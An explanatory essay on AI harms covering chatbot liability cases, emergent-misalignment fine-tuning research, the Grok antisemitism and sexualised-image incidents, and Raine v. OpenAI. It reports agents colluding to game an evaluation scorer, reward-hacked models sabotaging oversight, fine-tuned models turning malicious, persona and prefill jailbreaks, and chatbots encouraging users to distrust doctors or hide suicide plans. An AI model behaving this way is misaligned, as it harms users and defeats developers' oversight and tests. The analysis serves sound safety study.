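If a user asks for the birthday of a little-known researcher and the model doesn't have that information, it should answer "I don't know." If a user asks for a protocol for growing a dangerous pathogen, the model should refuse because of what the user could do with it, even if it has the expertise in biology to answer with 95% confidence.

Refusal training on the second request teaches the model to recognise dangerous content. A question about a birthday contains none, so the model will go on inventing dates. The scoring rule doesn't account for danger, so training with it alone would encourage the model to help the attacker. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 95% sure of the protocol can expect 0.8 points for providing it.

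Winters's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have ended his conversations automatically, as it already does when users ask for copyrighted song lyrics or how to make poison. A classifier can recognise those requests from their content. It would have much more trouble recognising a false diagnosis, because the same sentence may be true of one patient and false of another. Blocking all health questions would stop the false answers, but also many useful ones.

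Software could more easily look for signs of an emergency in what the user writes. On 10 June 2025, Winters was lying on the floor, too dizzy to walk, after crawling to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far he was from his recliner, and it allegedly explained how to get back into the chair. Someone in that state needs a doctor, so a safeguard could send him to one without diagnosing him or judging his intentions.

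OpenAI's newer health product may not do this reliably either. Winters's lawyers cite a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, which tested ChatGPT Health on 60 medical scenarios written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. According to the lawyers, ChatGPT Health missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies, and its crisis alerts became less reliable as the danger increased. Because the study tested ChatGPT Health on written scenarios, it can't show how GPT-4o responded to Winters a year earlier.

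### Searching for sources and reasoning for longer

Studies cited by Kalai and colleagues found that models hallucinate less when they can search for documents and use them to answer. This helps most with facts such as birthdays, which a model may have seen only once in training or not at all. But when a search fails to find the answer, a model trained to guess will still guess.

Searching does little to prevent calculation mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. The correct answer is one. Models that write out their reasoning first can count letters correctly because they can go through the word one letter at a time.

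But reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Both small OpenAI models reason before answering, and o4-mini still got three-quarters of the SimpleQA questions wrong without web search.

### Who pays for a false statement

In an early Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline had to compensate a customer for a false answer from the chatbot on its website. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

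Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, rejected the argument, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

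A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described Mark Walters, an American radio host, as accused of embezzling money. The journalist soon established that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued for defamation, and in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong. It also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

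Neither decision binds the court in California, and the two differ on the fact that matters most to Winters, which is whether the person believed the chatbot. Moffatt did and lost money, whereas the journalist in Georgia didn't. Winters says he believed ChatGPT and nearly died. He is also suing over the warnings that helped OpenAI in Georgia, which he claims were inadequate.

### Over-reliance and disclaimers

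Winters's behaviour, as he describes it, was the over-reliance that Parasuraman and Riley called misuse. It may not be unusual. Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* cites a Mesothelioma Center survey in which 52% of Americans had used AI to check their symptoms. One in three of those said they would skip or delay medical care if AI told them it wasn't necessary. People don't always do what they tell a survey, but if even a small fraction of this group did, many patients would miss or delay care.

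OpenAI warned users in a standard label that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" and that they should check important information. The warning is true and gives users some reason for caution, but it appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. An abstention is more useful because it applies to a particular question. If ChatGPT had written that it couldn't tell from a description why Winters was dizzy, and that he needed an examination, he would have known not to rely on ChatGPT for that answer.

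The rest of the conversation can also weaken the label's effect. According to Tech Justice Law, ChatGPT told Winters that most people, "even doctors", misunderstood what he was going through. A user who believes that has less reason to check with a doctor. Winters did question the advice, but he did so by repeatedly asking ChatGPT itself whether it was certain that he didn't need professional help.

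Members of his church urged him to go to hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse. OpenAI can argue that he ignored them as well as its own warnings, and a jury might hold him partly responsible. That argument is weaker if the jury accepts that ChatGPT encouraged him to discount what they told him, and a general warning is a poor defence if the product then persuades the user to ignore it.

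## Fine-tuning experiments that separate obeying harmful requests from harmful conduct

A model may help a malicious user, and it may also harm a user who asked for nothing harmful. If one trait causes both behaviours, training a model to refuse to help someone poison people should also make it safer for patients and job applicants. The developer has to address each behaviour separately if they come from different traits. Researchers can test whether the behaviours share a cause by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. They change one behaviour and check whether the other changes too.

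### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for a simple program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. When they then asked the model for its thoughts on humans and AIs, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. Its answers to other questions sometimes praised Nazis or gave advice that could injure anyone who followed it. They called this spread of harmful behavior from a narrow task to unrelated questions "emergent misalignment".

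How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected after seeing interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The model might simply have lost its safety training. To check this, Betley and colleagues compared it with a "jailbroken" model, which was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The blogger yongzx explains in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"* that 98% of the jailbroken model's training examples were harmless and 2% showed the assistant complying with a harmful request, such as one for instructions on extracting poison from a plant.

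| Model | Harmful requests | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | Mostly refuses | Misaligned answers 20% of the time on the selected questions, 6% on the fixed set |
| Fine-tuned to comply | Refuses much less often | Almost no misaligned answers |

In a talk on *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, concluded that the insecure-code model "just does not act like a jailbroken model". The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the insecure-code model also did worse than the jailbroken model on tests of deception and truthfulness. A tester who used only harmful requests would therefore have wrongly judged the insecure-code model safer for ordinary users.

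The insecure-code model is good evidence that a model can do harm unprompted without becoming more obedient to malicious users. The jailbroken model is weaker evidence that a model can become more obedient without doing harm unprompted, because only 2% of its training examples were harmful. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a little harmless data can hide misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat, and it gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers as Python code, like the training examples, the rate was 25%. The harmless data in the jailbroken model's training set could have hidden something similar.

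In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had post-trained without examples of refusal and then rewarded for answering every query. It gave misaligned answers to 7% of their test prompts, but these came from a few narrow areas and the model showed no general malice. In one of those areas, the model suggested suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't raised it. Wang and colleagues think the helpful-only training probably caused this.

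### Asking for insecure code for a lesson

In a second control, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. This changed the intention that the examples implied, and the broad misalignment almost disappeared. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way still write insecure code about as often as those trained on the original data.

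Evans suggests that this happens because a malicious assistant would be more likely than a well-meaning one to slip a flaw into a beginner's program. Training on thousands of such examples would therefore favour changes that make the assistant more malicious, and nothing in the data would counteract them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the request matters. Suppose the odds that an assistant is malicious start at 1 to 99. A malicious assistant hides a flaw in half of its programs and a well-meaning one in 1%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.01 = 50, so that after *n* programs

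odds = (1/99) × 50ⁿ.

One program with an unrequested flaw raises the probability of malice from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the probability doesn't change. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the reasoning predicts the result of the lesson control. It may also help explain the jailbroken model, since an assistant can answer a harmful request out of obedience rather than malice.

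Later tests found some misalignment in the lesson control. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they worded the questions like the training data, mentioning a class and "legitimate purposes", the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone didn't cause the misalignment.

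Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, failed to reproduce the contrast in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while versions trained on the lesson data did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first step of training, where the insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers, but this push was evidently too small to determine how the model behaved after hundreds of steps.

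### Persona features

The calculation treats the assistant as a character whose nature can be inferred from the training data. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first showed that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance also made the model broadly misaligned, so the effect isn't limited to code. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

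They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally representing a recognisable concept. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad data. They tested each by "steering", which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations or subtracting it, as earlier researchers had done with the refusal direction. Steering towards the most influential features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from them suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

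The strongest feature normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, so the model also takes on their other behaviour.

The feature also responds strongly to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character, so misuse and careless training can apparently activate the same part of the model. "DAN", a character from a well-known jailbreak, even appeared in the written reasoning of some models that Wang and colleagues had rewarded for bad advice.

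*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a persona jailbreak that starts with the user. Its researchers told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker involved in insider trading. The model's activations moved far from those of its usual assistant character, and it gave harmful information. When the researchers limited that movement, the model still accepted the role but refused the requests or offered ethical alternatives. This was a single example, but the same limit might in principle also help against harm that starts in training.

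Several later experiments support some version of the persona account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. A search of a million web documents for text that activates these features turned up stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on bad data also weakens some features, and that restoring certain ones makes the model behave better.

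Nadaf extracted a persona signal from Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning the model on a narrow bad behaviour. Removing the signal from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random signal of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona signal to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing it during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Misaligned answers may therefore have disappeared because the model never learned that behaviour, which would do little to explain why learning it leads to broader misalignment.

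*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) calls the original talk of a "malicious persona" vague, and examines whether the spread of misalignment is surprising given how the base model represents the data. Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how AI assistants behave, but less sure how completely they explain that behavior.

### Different weights for the two behaviours

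The best evidence for two separate mechanisms comes from deleting parts of a model. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and gave every weight *W* a score:

*I* = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*, where *L* = −log *p*(harmful answer | request).

The score *I* estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. If *I* is negative, deleting the weight should make the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for harmless tasks.

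Deleting at most about 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. Deleting weights chosen using requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful compliance rely on some of the same weights. The models could still recognise a harmful request and explain the danger.

But deleting those weights did not protect models from emergent misalignment. The edited models still became broadly misaligned when Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Deleting a different small set of weights, chosen using the bad advice, reduced the broad misalignment, and the models still learned to give bad advice on the topic they were trained on. Orgad and colleagues conclude that harmful compliance and emergent misalignment are distinct problems.

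This is compatible with a persona feature that both jailbreaks and bad training can activate. A jailbreak that asks the model to play a villain may work through the same character that bad training strengthens. Another common jailbreak writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue, which doesn't obviously require a character. The overlap may therefore exist, but only for some attacks.

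"Harmful conduct" may not be a single trait either. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight behaviours, including discrimination, hallucination and help with dangerous activities, while recording refusals separately. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had worsened, so a developer who sees only the overall rate can't tell whether the problem is discrimination or hallucination.

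### Attempts to replicate the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but when they repeated the training on 12 open models, it appeared consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They asked versions of one of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code said it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

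Insecure code may be an unusually weak trigger for harmful conduct. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London got higher rates of it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. Smaller models that show no harmful conduct after training on insecure code may still show it after training on bad advice.

Most of Schreiber and Goldstein's affected models learned the coding skill before they became misaligned. Stopping training early preserved an average of 93% of the skill and avoided the broad misalignment. This is an easy remedy for a company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes, provided it tests the model at several points during training.

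Repairing a model afterwards is less certain. Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for just 35 steps, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments was largely an artefact of differences in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Dubiński and colleagues trained their insecure-code GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless examples, which brought misaligned answers to the standard questions close to zero, but a prompt resembling the original code still produced one about once in 250 attempts.

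### What training against one harm does to the other

The experiments on emergent misalignment favour remedies other than refusal, such as checking the fine-tuning data and testing the model on ordinary questions, including some that resemble the training data. Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though their usual tests did not yet detect any misalignment. A developer with access to the model's activations could use this increase as an early warning.

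When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, the normal version became about as misaligned as the helpful-only version, which lacked refusal training. This is among the clearest results in favour of separate remedies, because the training meant to prevent misuse gave little protection against misalignment.

The result was different when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. When the grader rewarded bad answers, a helpful-only version of the reasoning model o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. In this experiment, training against misuse seemed to limit harmful conduct as well.

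Reducing refusals on one topic can also make a model less safe on others, as *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) sometimes found. Adding training examples from the affected topics largely fixed this while keeping refusals low on the chosen topic. Developers who reduce over-refusal should therefore test other topics too. Reducing harmful compliance can also have side effects. After Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights behind it, their models refused harmless questions about money more often.

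Good behaviour may also spread beyond the areas in which a model is trained. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved OpenAI's models on dozens of tests outside those areas, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. If this holds up, one training programme could reduce both harms, but developers would still need a different test for each.

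### Harm that no user requested

Like training on bad advice, training a model to cheat can have side effects. Wang and colleagues also studied a model trained to get credit on real coding tasks without solving them properly. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Neither ordinary questions nor malicious requests would have revealed the change.

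In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no user had asked them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated without permission, and the inquiry found coordinated efforts over several days to make the evaluation's scorer accept cheating. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had earlier said that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. On either account, the incident comes closest to what Shah and colleagues call misalignment, harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. It wasn't misuse, because no user intended the harm, and it wasn't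 a simple error, because the agents kept working towards a goal for days. Shah and colleagues' advice to treat the model as an untrusted insider fits the case better than refusal training, which would not have addressed it.

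## Grok: antisemitic posts in 2025 and sexualised images in 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot with its own account on X, the social network Musk also owns. Anyone on X can mention Grok under a post, and its reply appears in public. In July 2025 some of those replies were antisemitic, including at least one to a harmless question. From late December 2025, people used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The July posts were mainly an output harm and the images mainly misuse, but in both cases xAI's design choices made the harm easy to cause.

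### The posts of July 2025

xAI steers Grok partly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. In early July 2025 the company added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler in several replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

Users provoked some of these posts but not all. One user asked who was in a screenshot from an account that had celebrated the deaths of children in Texas floods. Grok gave the name on the account, Steinberg, and said of the surname "every damn time", a phrase antisemites use to blame Jews for whatever has gone wrong. The account was apparently a fake, meant to cause outrage. When someone asked a leading question about which twentieth-century figure would deal best with such a problem, Grok named Hitler. As screenshots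 spread, other users tried to get worse answers.

xAI deleted posts, briefly stopped Grok from replying in text, and removed the new line from the system prompt. But in an apology on 12 July it blamed an update that had restored some old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, Grok had therefore imitated extremist posts in the same thread when it should have answered responsibly or declined. The company said that the underlying language model had not changed.

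In the fine-tuning experiments, narrow training data changed a model's whole character. With Grok, a few lines of instructions apparently had a similar effect without any training. Imitation explains the replies in already hateful threads better than it explains the remark about the surname, since that user had only asked who someone was.

Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated, and xAI promised changes "to prevent further abuse". Both statements put some of the blame on users. But people had tried to provoke Grok before that week, and according to xAI the decisive change was to Grok's instructions. Refusal training would not have prevented Grok's answer to the question about the screenshot, because the request was harmless. A filter on Grok's answers could have helped, because a hateful post can be recognised on its own, unlike an unfairly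 low score on a CV. xAI said on 8 July that it had started blocking hate speech before Grok could post it.

### How many images Grok made

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy mode" that let users generate adult content, according to AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). On 29 December, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs, according to an article on Newswav. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

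*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published by AI Forensics, was the first large analysis of the images. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok from 25 December to 1 January and used a language model to sort them. At least a quarter were requests for images. The later policy brief overstates this number by describing all 50,000 as image requests. About 95% of the posts were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post.

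Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users in the same week, and used a Google model to describe each one. According to the descriptions, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people presented as women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. Only 6% of the images showed public figures, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

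The Google model classified 2% of the images, about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Most of these were not sexualised, but Bouchaud examined them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. In some cases a teenager had posted a picture of herself with an innocent request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then replied asking Grok for sexualised versions, and it complied.

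Bouchaud's sample ended just as the surge began, but three later counts covered more of it. Conger and colleagues at The New York Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and scaled that share up to all 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted Grok's output over a single day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

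| Count | Period | Sexualised images | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | At least 1.8 million, women only | 200,000 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million, of men, women and children | 270,000 |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 an hour | 160,000 |

The daily averages are close enough to make the scale credible. CCDH's sample was large, so sampling error could change its 65% share by less than one percentage point. Its definition matters more, because it counted images of anyone in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. The news agency AFP points out that CCDH didn't say how many people had consented. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, so the three million images were not necessarily all misuse.

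CCDH also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. The estimate is based on 101 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which is appalling even at the low end.

### Who was to blame

On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's Safety account posted a similar warning, and X referred the BBC to that post when asked for comment, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). xAI's terms of service already made users responsible for Grok's output. Later that month Musk said Grok refuses illegal requests, but "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected.

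But AI Forensics found that simple requests in plain language were enough to produce the images, without any hacking, and it calls this "foreseeable misuse". Virginia's Attorney General, who sued Musk's companies in November 2026, does allege that users traded jailbreaks to get around Grok's limits. Musk's explanation may therefore be true of some images, but not of the many that Grok produced from plain requests.

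According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), the lawsuit also quotes Grok's system prompt, which told the model to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily imply that someone is underage. Either word in a request for a sexual image is an obvious warning sign, and these instructions encouraged the model to discount it. Virginia argues that xAI removed standard safeguards to win users, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

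Regulators focused on what the company had done beforehand. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, set out to determine whether X had assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, and whether it had taken appropriate steps to keep illegal images from people in the UK. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a similar inquiry into how X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. India's government told X both to punish offending users and to review Grok's technology and governance, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

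Some evidence suggests that X had prepared badly. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three reports. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

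### The restrictions and what testers still found

On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but anyone who paid could still make them. AI Forensics found that accounts with X's paid verification made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Requiring payment may deter people who want to stay anonymous, but it doesn't protect the person in the photograph from users who pay. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that the limit "simply made that generation profitable".

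About a week later, X said that no user, including paying subscribers, could use Grok's account to produce images of real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block users in countries where such images are illegal from making them. This block depends on the user's location, so it does little to protect a British woman if someone in a country with laxer laws edits her photograph.

AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. X announced its block on editing images of real people only on 14 or 15 January, so the drop may reflect the limit to paying users or unannounced changes by X.

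Testers soon found gaps in the new limits. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content was nudity or sexual activity. It reported some of the material, which appeared to show minors, to the French authorities. These conversations may not be typical of Grok's users, but the material was far more explicit than what Grok had posted on X.

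The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the person pictured had not consented. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that hackers were responsible. A model usually can't tell whether someone in a photograph has agreed to an edit, but in these tests users supplied that information.

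X was also slow to remove the images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Some images stayed available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts. In their November lawsuits, Virginia and Oregon allege that Grok can still make sexualised images of people without their consent and advises users on how to get around its limits (The Record, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images*, 2026).

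### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January 2026. On 14 October it said it was now deciding whether X had met its legal duties. It had found that some users who hadn't verified their age could see pornography on X, but the company had since changed its systems. Ofcom therefore narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints. If it finds a breach, it must first issue a provisional decision and let X respond. It can then fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

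The European Commission's investigation, which began on 26 January, was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. The Commission said at the start that the risks "seem to have materialised", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). The Commission may not have power over the whole product, because the Digital Services Act covers large platforms such as X but doesn't clearly cover an AI system such as Grok, as Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) explains. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. A ruling along these lines would stop platforms from leaving a built-in chatbot out of their risk reports.

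California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January. The Record's 23 November report on the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits mentioned the investigation but gave no outcome. Both states sued under consumer protection laws. Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards and wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. That claim depends on what the companies told the public and what they did, so the court may not have to decide how to divide the blame for each image between Grok and the user.

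In January, French prosecutors widened an earlier investigation of X to include the deepfakes. They suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March report in Le Monde that Vergnolle links to.

### Whether "misuse" lets the developer off

*Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, states that Grok "was being misused". This wording arguably makes the users look like the only people who did anything, since the company behind Grok used the same word when it blamed "bad actors".

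The incident also doesn't fit some definitions of misuse well. The users acted deliberately, but it is less clear that they acted against the developer's wishes. X's rules prohibited sexual images made without consent, but xAI had promoted a "spicy" mode, and Musk joked about the bikini pictures as they spread. If Virginia proves that the company wanted weak safeguards, the case will look more like misuse by the powerful actors Shlegeris worries about than like a hacker deceiving a careful developer. A plain request for a bikini picture also doesn't meet NIST's 2025 definition, because it doesn't get around any technical restriction, but it does meet the broader definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

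Changes in the number of images are better evidence of the company's responsibility. Output rose fourteenfold after X promoted photo editing and Musk posted his bikini picture, then fell when X restricted access. The number of people willing to humiliate a stranger probably did not change that much within two weeks. Curiosity and press coverage probably added to the surge, but X had made the request easy and the result public. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, so this was not the work of a few skilled attackers. X could change the tool for all of them in a day, whereas prosecuting them would take years.

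None of this excuses the users. Someone who asks for a sexualised picture of a teenager does wrong, however easy the tool makes it, and the company is right that such users should face prosecution. But calling the request misuse describes the user's intent and leaves open whether the developer took reasonable care. Shah and colleagues, for example, leave most of the remedies for misuse to the developer. The term shifts blame away from the company only if the company treats the user's guilt as proof that it was not at fault itself.

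The two incidents still called for different safeguards. xAI could remove the main cause of the July posts by deleting a few instructions, and it could have caught the problem before release by testing the update on ordinary questions. The images needed a safeguard that would work against people determined to get them. X knew who had posted each photograph and who was asking Grok to change it, so it could have refused from the start to undress people in other users' pictures. Some users would then have saved a photograph and uploaded it as their own, so X would also have needed testers who tried to get around the rule.

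## Raine v. OpenAI: a dispute over who misused what

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the company replied that his own "misuse" had contributed to his death. The user OpenAI blames is also the victim, unlike the Grok users xAI had blamed for what they did to other people.

### What the family alleges

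Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* sets out the family's case. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety, and from January 2025 he discussed suicide with it in detail. ChatGPT allegedly gave him information he could use to harm himself and offered to draft a farewell note. When he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to hide them. His use rose from less than an hour a day in December to nearly four hours a day by March.

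His parents make seven claims. Two rely on strict product liability, which can make a company pay for harm from a defective product however careful it was. In these, the parents allege that GPT-4o's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger. In two more, they accuse OpenAI of negligence, or a lack of reasonable care, in both the design and the warnings. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and the losses Adam could have claimed himself if he had lived.

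The family's lawyers argue that ChatGPT was defective because some of its features made users dependent on it. It remembered personal details by default, wrote as if it felt empathy, agreed too readily and kept conversations going. They also blame changes in OpenAI's written rules. From 2022 the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a longer rulebook for its models. The new rules required ChatGPT to encourage people in distress to seek support and to give them crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". A revision in February 2025 moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care, though it still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

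The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI gave up a clear safety rule to keep users talking. They overstate the old rule when they call it a ban on any discussion of suicide, because its wording covered requests for certain kinds of content. There is also a good reason not to end a conversation with someone in distress, who may have nobody else to talk to at that moment. But a model that stays in the conversation has to respond safely to whatever comes next, and the family says ChatGPT didn't.

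### OpenAI's answer

In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, TechSpot reports. OpenAI's terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts.

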